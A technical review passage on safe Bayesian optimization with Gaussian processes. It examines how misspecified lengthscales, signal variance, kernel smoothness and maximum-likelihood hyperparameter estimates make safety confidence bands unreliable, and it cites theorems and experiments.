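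A stalled search is a bigger problem in some applications than in others. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile network antennas, for example by changing their tilt, while keeping signal strength acceptable for enough users. They use a squared-exponential kernel and a version of SafeOpt that handles several safety constraints. Testing one setting can take up to a day, so taking many small steps is impractical. They also warn that with a poor initial safe set and conservative settings, the algorithm may never leave the region around its starting point.

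Their remedy is to start the model with data from the most similar antenna elsewhere in the network, by default ten points. In one of their examples, this produced three separate safe regions before the search began. This could save many days of testing, but it also makes the lengthscale more important. The model certifies a neighbourhood around each transferred point, and the size of that neighbourhood is proportional to the lengthscale. If the lengthscale is too long, the model can join separate regions across an unmeasured gap, as it did with the two readings at 0 and 7.

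### What shortening does to the function space

Both conditions of the confidence theorems, membership of the RKHS and a norm of at most $B$, depend on the lengthscale. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, studied how, as part of an analysis of a standard optimizer without safety constraints. The starting point is a formula that expresses the norm through frequencies. For a function on the whole real line,

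$$\|f\|_k^2 = \int \frac{|\hat f(\xi)|^2}{\hat k(\xi)}\,d\xi,$$

where $\hat f(\xi)$ measures how strongly the frequency $\xi$ is present in the function, and $\hat k(\xi)$ does the same for the kernel. Smooth kernels contain very little of the high frequencies, so $\hat k(\xi)$ is tiny there. Dividing by it makes any high-frequency part of the function very expensive.

A shorter lengthscale spreads the kernel over a wider range of frequencies. This makes high frequencies cheaper and low ones slightly more expensive. Bull proved that a function in the RKHS for one lengthscale also belongs to the RKHS for every shorter one. If the lengthscales in the $d$ input dimensions shrink from $\ell_i$ to $\ell_i'$, the norm satisfies

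$$\|f\|_{\ell'}^2 \le \left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_i'}\right)\|f\|_{\ell}^2.$$

With one input, making the lengthscale four times shorter can at most double the norm. A user with a valid bound of $B = 10$ can therefore switch to the shorter lengthscale and keep the guarantee by using $B = 20$. Leaving $B$ at 10 would not be enough for every function, so the theorem does not automatically cover a short lengthscale either.

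Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, used this result to build an optimizer that shortens the lengthscales as it runs. When it divides every lengthscale by $g$, it multiplies the norm bound by $g^d$. Bull's inequality requires only $g^{d/2}$, so the larger factor is valid but makes the band wider than necessary.

The effect of shortening the lengthscales grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a controller with four parameters, halving all the lengthscales can multiply the norm by 4. It also allows the measurements to provide more information about the function, because the model treats them as less closely related. For the squared-exponential kernel, Berkenkamp and colleagues show that the upper limit on the maximum information gain $\gamma_t$ grows by a factor of $2^d$, which is 16 here. Since $\gamma_t$ appears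 under a square root in the scaling factor, the allowance for noise could roughly quadruple, as could the allowance for the norm. The posterior standard deviation also increases, which widens the band further.

### What lengthening does to it

No comparable inequality exists for making a squared-exponential lengthscale longer. Take the function $f(x) = \exp(-x^2/2)$, a single smooth bump. It is the kernel with lengthscale 1, centred at 0, so its norm for that lengthscale is exactly 1. Putting it into the frequency formula for a model with lengthscale $\ell$ gives

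$$\|f\|_{\ell}^2 = \frac{1}{\ell\sqrt{2 - \ell^2}} \qquad \text{for } \ell < \sqrt{2}.$$

The norm is 1.7 at $\ell = 0.25$ and 1.9 at $\ell = 1.4$, both within the limit of 2 from Bull's inequality. At $\ell = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ the integral becomes infinite and the bump no longer belongs to the space, so no $B$ is valid at this or any longer lengthscale. Any increase in the lengthscale, however small, excludes some functions that were in the original space. Fiedler and colleagues note that a textbook by Steinwart and Christmann gives a complete account of which squared-exponential spaces contain which others.

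If the bump is excluded from a squared-exponential RKHS on the whole line, it is also excluded on every interval, however short, because functions in this RKHS are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere else.

On a finite grid, every function has a finite norm, but that norm can be very large when the lengthscale is wrong. Under a model with lengthscale 4, matching the bump exactly at −2, 0 and 2 requires a norm of at least 4.9. Adding the values at −1 and 1 raises the minimum to about 69. A bound of $B = 10$ would therefore be ten times larger than needed for the correct lengthscale, but about seven times too small for the wrong one.

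The predictions have the same problem. If the model with lengthscale 4 receives noise-free readings of the bump at −2, 0 and 2, it predicts 0.765 at $x = 1$, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The true value is 0.607, which is 8.5 standard deviations lower. This input lies between two measurements, where users would normally trust a regression model most, and the model overestimates, which is the dangerous direction. A model with lengthscale 0.25 would predict roughly 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This prediction is nearly useless, but the true value is within one standard deviation of it.

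A lengthscale that is too long does less harm with Matérn kernels, because their high frequencies fade much more slowly. Bull shows that lengthening the lengthscale by a factor of $t$ keeps every function in the space and multiplies its squared norm by at most a constant times $t^{2\nu}$. For the Matérn kernel itself, the frequency formula gives a constant of 1. With $\nu = 3/2$ and a lengthscale four times too long, a function whose norm was 10 can have any norm between 5 and 80, so a valid $B$ still exists but may be eight times larger than the user thinks. Shortening the lengthscale by the same factor could at most double the norm.

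This is a reason to choose a shorter lengthscale when the evidence is weak, especially with a squared-exponential kernel. It doesn't establish how short the lengthscale needs to be, and the inequality doesn't help without a valid norm bound for the longer lengthscale.

### A signal variance that is too small

Underestimating the signal variance also narrows the band. In the example with one reading, the signal standard deviation $\sigma_f$ multiplies the posterior standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, so setting $\sigma_f$ to 0.5 instead of the correct 1 has the same effect as replacing $\beta = 2$ with $\beta = 1$. With the correct lengthscale of 1, the certified distance grows from 0.47 to 0.83, and a point at the new distance has a 16% probability of being unsafe.

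A wrong signal variance never removes a function from the RKHS. Halving $\sigma_f$ doubles every norm, so a correct norm bound for the rescaled kernel cancels the error. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fix the signal variance at 1 and let the norm bound $B$ account for the function's size. Users who set $\beta$ to a constant don't get this correction.

A short lengthscale protects the user only if the band is wide enough where there are no data, so a small signal variance can also make it dangerous. Far from the data, the band returns to $\pm\beta\sigma_f$. If the threshold is −1.5 and $\beta = 2$, the correct $\sigma_f = 1$ gives a lower bound of −2 there, and the algorithm has to collect data before it can go further. With $\sigma_f = 0.5$, the lower bound is −1, so the model certifies every input before the first measurement.

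### Evidence from simulations and a race car

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with lengthscales that were too long and too short. They again ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, this time from a Matérn kernel. They used the determinant formula with the correct $B$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and only the lengthscale was wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues report that, with a lengthscale four times too long, 12.57% of all runs tested an unsafe input, as did 943 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because 943 of 10,000 is 9.43%, and the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. Both figures appear in the preprint of March 2024 and in the journal version of September 2024. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since an average of 1.257% is compatible with a worst case of 9.43%, but that is a guess.

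The average is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion about the guarantee still holds. Whichever figure is correct, at least one function had a failure rate above 9%, although the formula was supposed to keep every function's rate below 1%. If they used $\nu = 3/2$, as they did elsewhere in the same experiments, the norm for the wrong lengthscale could have been as high as 80, so the failure is unsurprising. The Lipschitz constant was again valid, so the variant of SafeOpt that doesn't use one might have done worse.

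Fiedler and colleagues report only a loss of performance when the lengthscale is 0.2 times the true value, though a larger loss than with the overlong lengthscale. They give no count of unsafe runs, so the experiment doesn't directly confirm that the short lengthscale was safe. By Bull's inequality, the norm could have risen from 10 to as much as 22, so the guarantee no longer formally applied either.

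Fiedler and colleagues also ran an algorithm that determines safety without the GP and uses the GP only to decide which safe input to test. It lost performance too, so a stalled safe set can't be the whole explanation for the loss. A GP with too short a lengthscale predicts poorly between the measurements, which makes it hard to identify the good inputs among the safe ones.

Berkenkamp and colleagues show how data that seem good can lead to a lengthscale that is too long. Their test function is almost a straight line, except for one narrow bump that contains the maximum. The optimizer's measurements miss the bump, and lengthscales estimated from them are far too long because the model assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere. The band of two standard deviations then excludes the bump, and the optimizer settles on a lower peak. If the function had a narrow dip instead,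 a safe optimizer with the same band could wrongly certify inputs in the dip as safe.

The 2019 study that Stenger and colleagues cite for safety violations caused by wrong hyperparameters involved an autonomous race car. The learning algorithm searched for the fastest lap the car's controller could manage by adjusting a scale factor for the highest accelerations its trajectory planner could demand. Despite the violations, the study reported reliable operation in simulation and a successful trial on a full-size car. A long lengthscale can look reasonable in this application because, well below the limit of the tyres' grip, a slightly higher factor probably changes the car's behaviour only a little. Laps driven in that range suggest a slowly varying function, but near the limit the same increase can make the car slide.

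## Assuming the wrong smoothness

Even with the right lengthscale, the band can be far too narrow, because the kernel family also assumes how smooth the function is at very small distances. If the true function is rougher than the kernel family assumes, the band shrinks faster than the prediction error as measurements accumulate, so more data make the band less reliable. But in a short run with a wide band, the same mistake may do almost no harm.

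### Smoothness and lengthscale

The lengthscale stretches or compresses a function along its input axis. Recording an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies the lengthscale by about 57 but leaves the smoothness unchanged. Smoothness describes how the function looks under increasing magnification. A function with a well-defined slope looks more and more like a straight line, while a sample from a Matérn GP with $\nu = 1/2$ stays just as jagged.

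The difference is easiest to see in the kernel's frequencies. Up to constant factors, the two families have the frequency content

$$\hat k_{\nu}(\xi) \propto \left(\frac{2\nu}{\ell^2} + \xi^2\right)^{-(\nu + d/2)}, \qquad \hat k_{\mathrm{SE}}(\xi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\ell^2 \xi^2}{2}\right).$$

In the Matérn spectral density, the lengthscale $\ell$ sets the frequency at which the decline begins, and $\nu$ sets how steep the decline is. At high frequencies, $\ell$ changes the density only by a constant factor, so no choice of lengthscale can correct a wrong $\nu$.

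A "Matérn-3/2 function" can mean either a sample from a Matérn GP with $\nu = 3/2$ or a function in its RKHS, and the samples are rougher. In one dimension, the samples have a continuous first derivative but no second derivative, while functions in the RKHS also have a square-integrable second derivative. Below, $\nu$ is the smoothness parameter of the model's kernel, and $\nu_0$ is that of the GP that generated the true function.

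### Why the squared exponential extrapolates so confidently

A function has a finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel only if its frequency content falls off roughly as fast as $\exp(-\ell^2\xi^2/4)$. Such a function is analytic, and its Taylor series around any point converges to it everywhere. Its values on any short interval therefore determine the rest of it, so extrapolation is in principle exact under this assumption.

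Matérn kernels make no such assumption. Suppose someone had measured a function exactly at every input to the left of 0. In a Matérn model with $\nu = 3/2$, only the value and the slope at 0 help to predict what comes next, and with a signal variance of 1 the posterior variance at a distance $x$ to the right is

$$1 - e^{-y}\left(1 + y + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2\right), \qquad y = \frac{2\sqrt{3}\,x}{\ell}.$$

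Suppose a function is known exactly on an interval, and a Gaussian process with unit prior variance predicts its values past the end. With a Matérn kernel of $\nu = 3/2$, the predictive standard deviation is 0.50 at half a lengthscale past the end and 0.82 at a full lengthscale. With $\nu = 5/2$, the corresponding values are 0.28 and 0.68. With the squared exponential kernel, the standard deviation is zero at every distance.

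Assuming the wrong smoothness can make a model overconfident after only three readings. Suppose the true function is a sample from a Matérn GP with $\nu_0 = 3/2$, lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1. An engineer takes exact readings at −1, −0.5 and 0, then predicts the value at 0.5 using a squared-exponential kernel with the same lengthscale and signal variance. The model's standard deviation there is 0.21, but its error has a standard deviation of 0.86. With $\beta = 2$, the band misses the true value 62% of the time instead of 5%. With the correct kernel, the error would have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the wrong kernel makes the prediction less accurate and also narrows the band around it.

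### Predictions between measurements

Between measurements, the wrong kernel harms the prediction much less, but the band is still unreliable. The table shows the results of two squared-exponential models for the same kind of true function, with exact readings at equal distances to the left and right of the input where the prediction is made.

| Model's lengthscale | Distance to each reading | Model's standard deviation | Standard deviation of the actual error | How often the band with $\beta = 2$ misses |
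|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 79% |
| 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 2% |
| 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 42% |

In every row, the actual error is within about 1% of the error with the correct kernel, so an engineer who checked only the predictions would find nothing wrong with the model.

The table includes a shorter lengthscale because the same lengthscale implies different slopes in different kernel families. The slope of a Matérn-3/2 sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}/\ell$, compared with $1/\ell$ for the squared exponential. Dividing the squared exponential's lengthscale by $\sqrt{3}$ makes the typical slopes equal. This corrects the band completely when readings are 0.5 away, but the band fails again when they are 0.1 away. A shorter lengthscale can therefore compensate for wrong smoothness at one spacing, but not as the data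 get denser.

### What happens as the data get denser

Theorems describe this trend for Matérn kernels. Most of them come from the literature on kriging, as GP regression is called in geostatistics, and they assume noise-free measurements. Let $h$ be the largest distance from any input in the domain to the nearest measurement.

The posterior standard deviation shrinks at a rate that depends only on the model. In *On Prediction Properties of Kriging*, Wang, Tuo and Wu (2017) use an older result that the standard deviation is at most a constant times $h^{\nu}$. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (2020), Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues prove that it shrinks no faster than $h^{\nu}$ when the measurements are evenly spread.

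The error shrinks at a rate that depends on the true function. Tuo and Wang (2019), in *Kriging Prediction with Isotropic Matérn Correlations*, studied samples from a GP with smoothness $\nu_0$, predicted with a kernel that is too smooth. If the measurements are evenly spread, the average error over the domain falls like $h^{\nu_0}$, and the largest error only slightly more slowly. That is the best rate any predictor can achieve for such a function, so the prediction itself loses little. Dividing the error by the standard deviation gives

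$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{standard deviation}} \approx \frac{h^{\nu_0}}{h^{\nu}} = h^{-(\nu - \nu_0)},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. With $\nu = 5/2$ and $\nu_0 = 3/2$ the ratio is proportional to $1/h$, so it grows tenfold when $h$ falls tenfold. If the typical error was half a standard deviation at the first spacing, it is five standard deviations at the second, and a band with $\beta = 2$ or 3 that used to be valid now usually misses.

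Reducing $h$ tenfold takes about ten times as many measurements with one input, a hundred times as many with two, and ten thousand times as many for a controller with four parameters. Few safe optimization runs achieve that reduction over the whole domain. A model with the squared exponential kernel goes wrong with less data, because its standard deviation falls at least as fast as $h^{c/h}$ for some constant $c$, which is faster than any power of $h$.

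Even spacing is a restrictive assumption. Tuo and Wang's upper limit on the error contains an extra factor $\rho^{\nu - \nu_0}$, where $\rho$ is $h$ divided by half the smallest distance between two measurements. Clustered measurements make $\rho$ large. In simulations with $\nu_0 = 1.5$ and $\nu = 3.5$, they increased the number of measurements from 20 to 150. On a regular grid, the largest error fell twentyfold, with a fitted exponent of 1.498, almost exactly the theoretical 1.5. With randomly placed measurements, the fitted exponent was 0.11 and the error hardly fell. SafeOpt places its measurements near the edge of the safe set and near promising maxima, so its data are unlikely to be evenly spread, and an overly smooth kernel may then make the predictions unreliable as well as the band.

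### Assuming too little smoothness

Choosing a kernel rougher than the true one is much safer. The error and the standard deviation then both fall like $h^{\nu}$, so the band shrinks at the same rate as the error. Wang and colleagues proved that in this case, with high probability, the largest error over the domain is at most a constant times the largest standard deviation, up to a logarithmic factor. In 1988 and 1990, Michael Stein had studied the effect of a wrong kernel on the average squared error at one input at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, his papers had already shown that Matérn kernels are robust to a wrong choice.

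The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't provide a value for $\beta$. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) add in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* that such results don't show how to find suitable candidate kernels.

Assuming less smoothness, as a precaution, also slows the search. In the earlier example with a single exact reading of 1, a threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$, the squared exponential certified every input within 0.47 lengthscales. A Matérn kernel certifies inputs within 0.38 lengthscales with $\nu = 5/2$ and 0.32 with $\nu = 3/2$. The first step is therefore about a third shorter with $\nu = 3/2$, and the gap widens once there are enough data for the squared exponential to extrapolate. That seems a modest loss when the function's true smoothness is uncertain.

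### Estimating the signal variance

So far the signal variance has been fixed. Many users estimate it by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the data with the unknown function averaged out. Karvonen and colleagues show that this one adjustment limits the damage from wrong smoothness. For $N$ exact measurements $y$ and a kernel matrix $K$ computed with a signal variance of 1, the estimate has a simple form:

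$$\hat\sigma_f = \sqrt{\frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{N}} = \frac{\|\mu_N\|_k}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\mu_N$ is the posterior mean. If the true function is too rough for the kernel's RKHS, the mean must bend more and more sharply to pass through all the measurements, so its norm grows without limit. If the norm grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the estimate rises and widens the band.

Estimating the signal variance only partly corrects the overconfidence near a kink. Suppose a function of one input has a single kink, the measurements are evenly spaced a distance $h$ apart, and the kernel is Matérn with $\nu = 5/2$. Near the kink, the error shrinks in proportion to $h$, while the standard deviation for a fixed signal variance shrinks in proportion to $h^{5/2}$. Ten times as much data therefore makes the ratio of error to standard deviation about 32 times larger. If the signal variance is estimated instead,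 $\hat\sigma_f$ grows about tenfold, and the ratio grows only by a factor of about 3.2 ($\sqrt{10}$).

Karvonen and colleagues prove that this is the worst possible rate in general. However rough the function is, the error measured in estimated standard deviations grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They call this becoming "slowly" overconfident. Their experiments, on integrals of functions with up to 256 measurements, suggest that growth is often slower. They say that *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) contains a closely related result.

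The theorem has several conditions:

- The measurements contain no noise.
- The lengthscale and $\nu$ stay fixed, and only the signal variance is estimated.
- The result describes the limit of many measurements and says nothing definite about the first twenty.
- For functions outside the RKHS, the kernel must be of Matérn type, the measurements must be evenly spread, and the function must have one exact degree of smoothness and vanish near the edge of the domain.

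The theorem covers the squared exponential kernel only if the true function lies in its RKHS, so it does not apply when a user has chosen that kernel for a function with a kink. Estimating the lengthscale does not always solve this problem. *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) studies a close relative of the squared-exponential prior in an idealized model with noisy data. It proves that when the lengthscale is chosen by marginal likelihood, the credible sets eventually miss a large class of functions of finite smoothness.

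Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee safety. The estimate is one number for the whole domain, so it widens the band by the same factor everywhere, too little at the kink and too much where the function is smooth. For functions inside the RKHS, the estimate can also be too small, because the norm of the mean never exceeds $\|f\|_k$. This means $\hat\sigma_f$ is at most $\|f\|_k/\sqrt{N}$ and tends to zero as $N$ grows. With a norm of 10 and 20 exact measurements, the estimate is at most 2.2. Setting $\beta = 2$ then gives a band of at most 4.5 of the original standard deviations, less than half of the 10 that the confidence theorem requires.

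### An experiment in which the kernel hardly mattered

Fiedler and colleagues tested the most extreme version of this mistake in SafeOpt. They generated functions from a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and gave the algorithm a squared-exponential kernel with the same lengthscale. Over 20 rounds, performance looked essentially the same as with the correct kernel. They suspect that the correct lengthscale matters more than the correct kernel family. They don't report how many runs were unsafe in this test, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety.

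Several features of the experiment made the wrong kernel less harmful. The test functions were weighted sums of finitely many Matérn kernel functions, which are much smoother than samples from the corresponding GP. Their second derivative is continuous, and their third derivative jumps only at isolated points. On Karvonen and colleagues' scale their smoothness is 3.5, compared with about 1.5 for the samples in the table above. They still lie outside the squared-exponential RKHS on an interval, so no value of $B$ was valid for them in the confidence theorem, but the difference is hard to notice over 20 measurements.

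The band was also very wide. The scaling factor was above 10 because the algorithm used the functions' Matérn norm as its bound, and the GP's noise variance was 0.01. After one measurement, the standard deviation at the tested input was still about 0.1, so the band extended about one unit to each side. With this much noise, the standard deviation can't fall as steeply as the noise-free theorems describe. In the table's second row, replacing $\beta = 2$ with $\beta = 10$ would lower the miss rate from 79% to 18%, and in the first row it would eliminate nearly all the misses.

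A valid Lipschitz constant controlled the growth of the safe set, so extrapolation relied on a limit on the function's slope. Without that limit, safety would have depended on how the kernel extrapolated.

The experiment is therefore a fair guide to short, noisy runs with a carefully computed $\beta$ and a known slope limit. The theorems matter more when there are many precise measurements and the user relies on the band between those measurements. Neither the experiment nor the theorems give much reassurance to an engineer who uses a squared-exponential kernel with $\beta = 2$ and no Lipschitz constant. That setup is closest to the example with three readings, where the band was too narrow from the start.

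## Estimating hyperparameters from a few safe measurements

When the lengthscale is unknown, software can estimate it from the measurements, usually by picking the hyperparameters that make the observed data most probable. This often works with plenty of well-spread data. But a safe run starts with a few measurements taken close together, and from these the method tends to pick a lengthscale that is far too long. The model then certifies inputs as safe even though the data contain almost no information about them.

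### Fit and complexity

For $t$ measurements, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(y_t \mid \theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y_t^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det(K_t + \sigma_n^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac{t}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the hyperparameters. The term with $y_t$ measures fit. It becomes strongly negative when the data vary in ways that are improbable under the model, for example when two neighbouring inputs give very different readings and the lengthscale is long.

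The determinant penalizes complexity. A model with a short lengthscale allows almost any combination of readings, so it spreads probability thinly and the determinant is large. A long lengthscale concentrates the probability on data sets in which nearby readings agree. If the readings agree, the long lengthscale gets the higher likelihood. Roughly speaking, the method picks the smoothest model consistent with the data. In safe exploration, the measurements that would rule out that model may lie in the region that the algorithm has to avoid.

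With fixed hyperparameters, the width of the band depends only on where the measurements were taken. Once the software re-estimates the lengthscale, the width also depends on the measured values, and a few similar readings can narrow the band across the whole domain.

### One reading, then two

With one reading $y$, the covariance matrix is the single number $v = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_n^2$, and the log likelihood is $-y^2/2v - \tfrac{1}{2}\log v$ plus a constant. The lengthscale doesn't appear in it. The likelihood is highest at $v = y^2$, but it doesn't determine how much of $v$ is signal and how much is noise.

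The software will still report a lengthscale. If the user has supplied a prior, this will be the most probable value under that prior. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) reports this result for a model fitted to one measurement. Without a prior, the software returns the value it started from.

Now suppose there are two readings, both equal to $a$. Let $c$ be the covariance between the function's values at the two inputs, which is $\sigma_f^2$ times their correlation. The log likelihood is

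$$-\frac{a^2}{v+c} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(v+c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(v-c) - \log 2\pi,$$

and its derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$\frac{a^2}{(v+c)^2} + \frac{c}{v^2-c^2}.$$

Both terms are positive whenever the readings are nonzero and the correlation is positive, so the likelihood rises with the correlation at every noise level and signal variance. Because the correlation approaches 1 only as the lengthscale grows without limit, the estimated lengthscale is infinite.

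Maximum likelihood can select an infinite lengthscale on very weak evidence. For two readings of 1 at inputs 0.5 apart, with a squared-exponential kernel, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, an infinite lengthscale has only 3.6 times the likelihood of a lengthscale of 1. Averaging over lengthscales would still give weight to the shorter ones, but a single estimate discards them. At an infinite lengthscale, the model treats the function as a constant. With $\beta = 2$, its lower bound is 0.85 at every input, so it certifies the entire domain as safe for a threshold of 0. If the software also estimates the noise, the likelihood at an infinite lengthscale grows without bound as the noise variance falls to zero.

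With the same known noise and signal variance, two readings near 1 give an infinite lengthscale estimate unless they differ by more than about 0.14, and noise alone produces differences of that size. For a function drawn from a GP with lengthscale 1 and measured at two inputs 0.1 apart, the estimate is infinite about 59% of the time, even though the kernel family, signal variance and noise are all correct.

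Readings of 1 and −1 with the same $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_n$ have the opposite effect. The estimate is zero because the likelihood is highest when the two values are uncorrelated. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the data were collected.

### What safe sampling does to the data

Safe exploration tends to produce nearly equal readings. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' first quadrotor experiment, the first three settings were close together near the seed, where the algorithm was working out the initial safe region. Any continuous function has similar values at inputs that are close enough, so these readings give little information about how the measured function behaves further away. A steep drop below the safety threshold would be the clearest evidence of a short lengthscale, but the algorithm is designed never to measure below that threshold.

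The same selection can make the signal variance too small. Suppose a function's values across the whole domain follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a safe algorithm measures only where the function is above 0. The values there have a standard deviation of 0.60. For Bayesian optimization in general, Stenger and colleagues recommend rescaling the measurements to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In this example, setting the signal variance to 1 after that rescaling would underestimate the function's standard deviation by 40%.

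A small example shows how a long lengthscale estimate leads to an unsafe test. Let the true function be $\cos x$ and the safety threshold 0, so inputs just beyond 1.57 on either side of zero are unsafe. The engineer measures at −0.1 and 0.1, and both readings happen to equal the true value, 0.995. The model has a squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f = 1$, $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$. It uses no Lipschitz constant, and the software caps the lengthscale at 4.

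Because the readings are equal, the lengthscale estimate goes to its limit of 4. The model then certifies as safe every input within 1.94 of zero. The confidence band is widest at the two edges, so SafeOpt tests one of them next, where the true value is −0.36. With a lengthscale of 1, the model would have certified only inputs within 0.65 of zero, and the true value at that distance is 0.80.

The unsafe reading corrects the estimate. Before it, a lengthscale of 4 had 1.6 times the likelihood of a lengthscale of 1. After it, a lengthscale of 1 has about 11 times the likelihood of a lengthscale of 4. But the correction came from an unsafe test, which safe optimization is supposed to prevent. If the long step had landed on a safe input with a similar value, the reading would have supported the long lengthscale and allowed an even longer step.

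### What theory says about estimated hyperparameters

Bull proved that estimating hyperparameters can prevent an ordinary optimizer from ever finding the optimum. The optimizer he studied uses expected improvement, so it tests the input where the model predicts the largest average gain over the best value so far. With fixed hyperparameters and exact measurements, it converges to the optimum for every function in the kernel's RKHS. With maximum likelihood estimates and a kernel of finite smoothness, such as a Matérn kernel, there are functions in the same space for which the best value it finds almost certainly never gets within some fixed distance of the optimum, however long it runs.

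The failure comes from the estimated signal variance, not the lengthscale, which stays between fixed limits in Bull's theorem. The formula for the signal variance divides by the number of measurements, so the estimate tends to zero for functions in the RKHS, and the model's uncertainty becomes too small in regions it hasn't explored. The function in Bull's counterexample is constant over some stretches. An engineer whose actuator saturates may well have such a function, though someone who takes the GP prior literally could dismiss the counterexample because a GP sample has constant stretches with probability zero.

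Bull's remedy is not to divide by the number of measurements. The optimizer then converges at the same rates as with fixed hyperparameters, as long as the lengthscale estimates stay within limits and the function belongs to the RKHS for the longest lengthscale allowed. This is enough for optimization but not for safety because, as Bull acknowledges, the repaired estimate can be far too small if the function has a spike nobody has measured. For a safe optimizer, that spike could be a narrow dip below the threshold.

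The estimate can also change sharply when the data change only slightly. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved this for noise-free data and any stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the separation between inputs. When maximum likelihood sets the lengthscale, there are data sets for which the ratio of the change in the predictions to a small change in the data has no upper bound.

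For example, with a squared-exponential kernel and $\sigma_f = 1$, two exact readings near 1 that are taken one unit apart and differ by $d$ give an estimated lengthscale of about $1/d$. A difference of 0.01 gives 100, and a difference of 0.001 gives 1,000. If the readings are equal, the estimate is infinite and the model has no uncertainty anywhere. Karvonen and Oates conclude that users may have to check the stability of their predictions case by case after fitting. Their theorem doesn't cover noisy data. A realistic noise variance prevents the uncertainty from vanishing completely, but the estimated lengthscale can still be infinite.

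### How often the band misses in practice

Capone and colleagues explain that the estimate is probably near the true hyperparameters when the likelihood has a sharp peak, but that the peak is often broad when there are few measurements. They used real data sets to test bands based on maximum likelihood estimates, and chose the training and test points at random.

| Data set | Inputs | Training points | Test values outside the band |
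|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 1 | 50 | 11% |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| Wine quality | 11 | 200 | 4% |
| Wine quality | 11 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 50 | 41% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 450 | 48% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 850 | 98% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 21 | 10,000 | 97% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those for a band of two standard deviations. Capone and colleagues set their scaling parameter to 2, but their formula takes its square root, so the band extends only about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. Even with a correct model, about 16% of the function's values would fall outside it. They also compared the band with noisy test values rather than with the function, which puts more values outside the band.

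Still, a narrow band can't explain why one data set gave 4% and another 98%. More data helped with the carbon dioxide series but not with the house prices or the robot arm. The points were chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of safe sampling, which could make the estimates worse.

### Estimates that are too short or never move

Short data series can also give lengthscales that are much too short. Topa and Honkela (2012), in *Gaussian process modelling of multiple short time series*, studied this problem because biologists often fit a separate GP to each of thousands of genes, with fewer than ten measurements per gene. They simulated noisy measurements of the function $\sin(x)/x$ at 5 to 15 evenly spaced inputs, with 1,000 data sets for each number of inputs. They set the lower limit for a plausible lengthscale at 0.82 times the spacing between measurements. Below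 this limit, more than 1% of the model's variation is at frequencies too high for the measurements to resolve.

With five measurements, almost every unconstrained fit gave a lengthscale below the limit. Such a model treats each reading as independent and passes through nearly all of them, so it fits the noise as if it were signal. In one example with seven measurements, the estimated noise variance was about 0.005, although the true value was 0.09. When the lower limit was enforced and the noise variance was restricted to a range around the true value, the model predicted the true function best in 68.5% of the five-measurement data sets, compared with 2.2% for the unrestricted model. In real gene data, only 13.9% of the fitted lengthscales were below the limit for one of four regulator proteins, and none were for the other three.

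Long lengthscale estimates are still a danger in safe runs, despite these results. Topa and Honkela spread their measurements over the whole curve, so neighbouring readings often differed a lot, as in the example with 1 and −1. A safe optimizer that has only measured near the seed has readings that differ little. Topa and Honkela's lower limit doesn't help there, because it only rules out short lengthscales.

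Software usually estimates the lengthscale by starting from some value and following the gradient of the likelihood uphill. With many inputs, the estimate may not move from that starting value. Papenmeier and colleagues drew a function of 1,000 inputs from a GP with a lengthscale of 0.5, measured it at up to ten random points, and started the search from about 0.69, the default in a popular library. After 500 steps, the estimate was still 0.69.

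This happens because random points in so many dimensions are very far apart. The typical distance in a 1,000-dimensional unit cube is about 13. With a lengthscale of 0.69, the Matérn kernel ($\nu = 5/2$) gives a correlation of roughly $5 \times 10^{-16}$ at that distance, so a small change in the lengthscale has no noticeable effect on the likelihood. An engineer could easily mistake the software's default for a value learned from the data.

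Papenmeier and colleagues solve the vanishing gradient problem by starting the search from a longer lengthscale, which works well for ordinary optimization. In a safe run, the longer starting value would be just as arbitrary and more dangerous. The problem should be rarer for controllers, since most have fewer than ten tunable parameters, but Papenmeier and colleagues found that the gradient can vanish even with few inputs if the search starts from a very short lengthscale.

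### Better optimization of the likelihood

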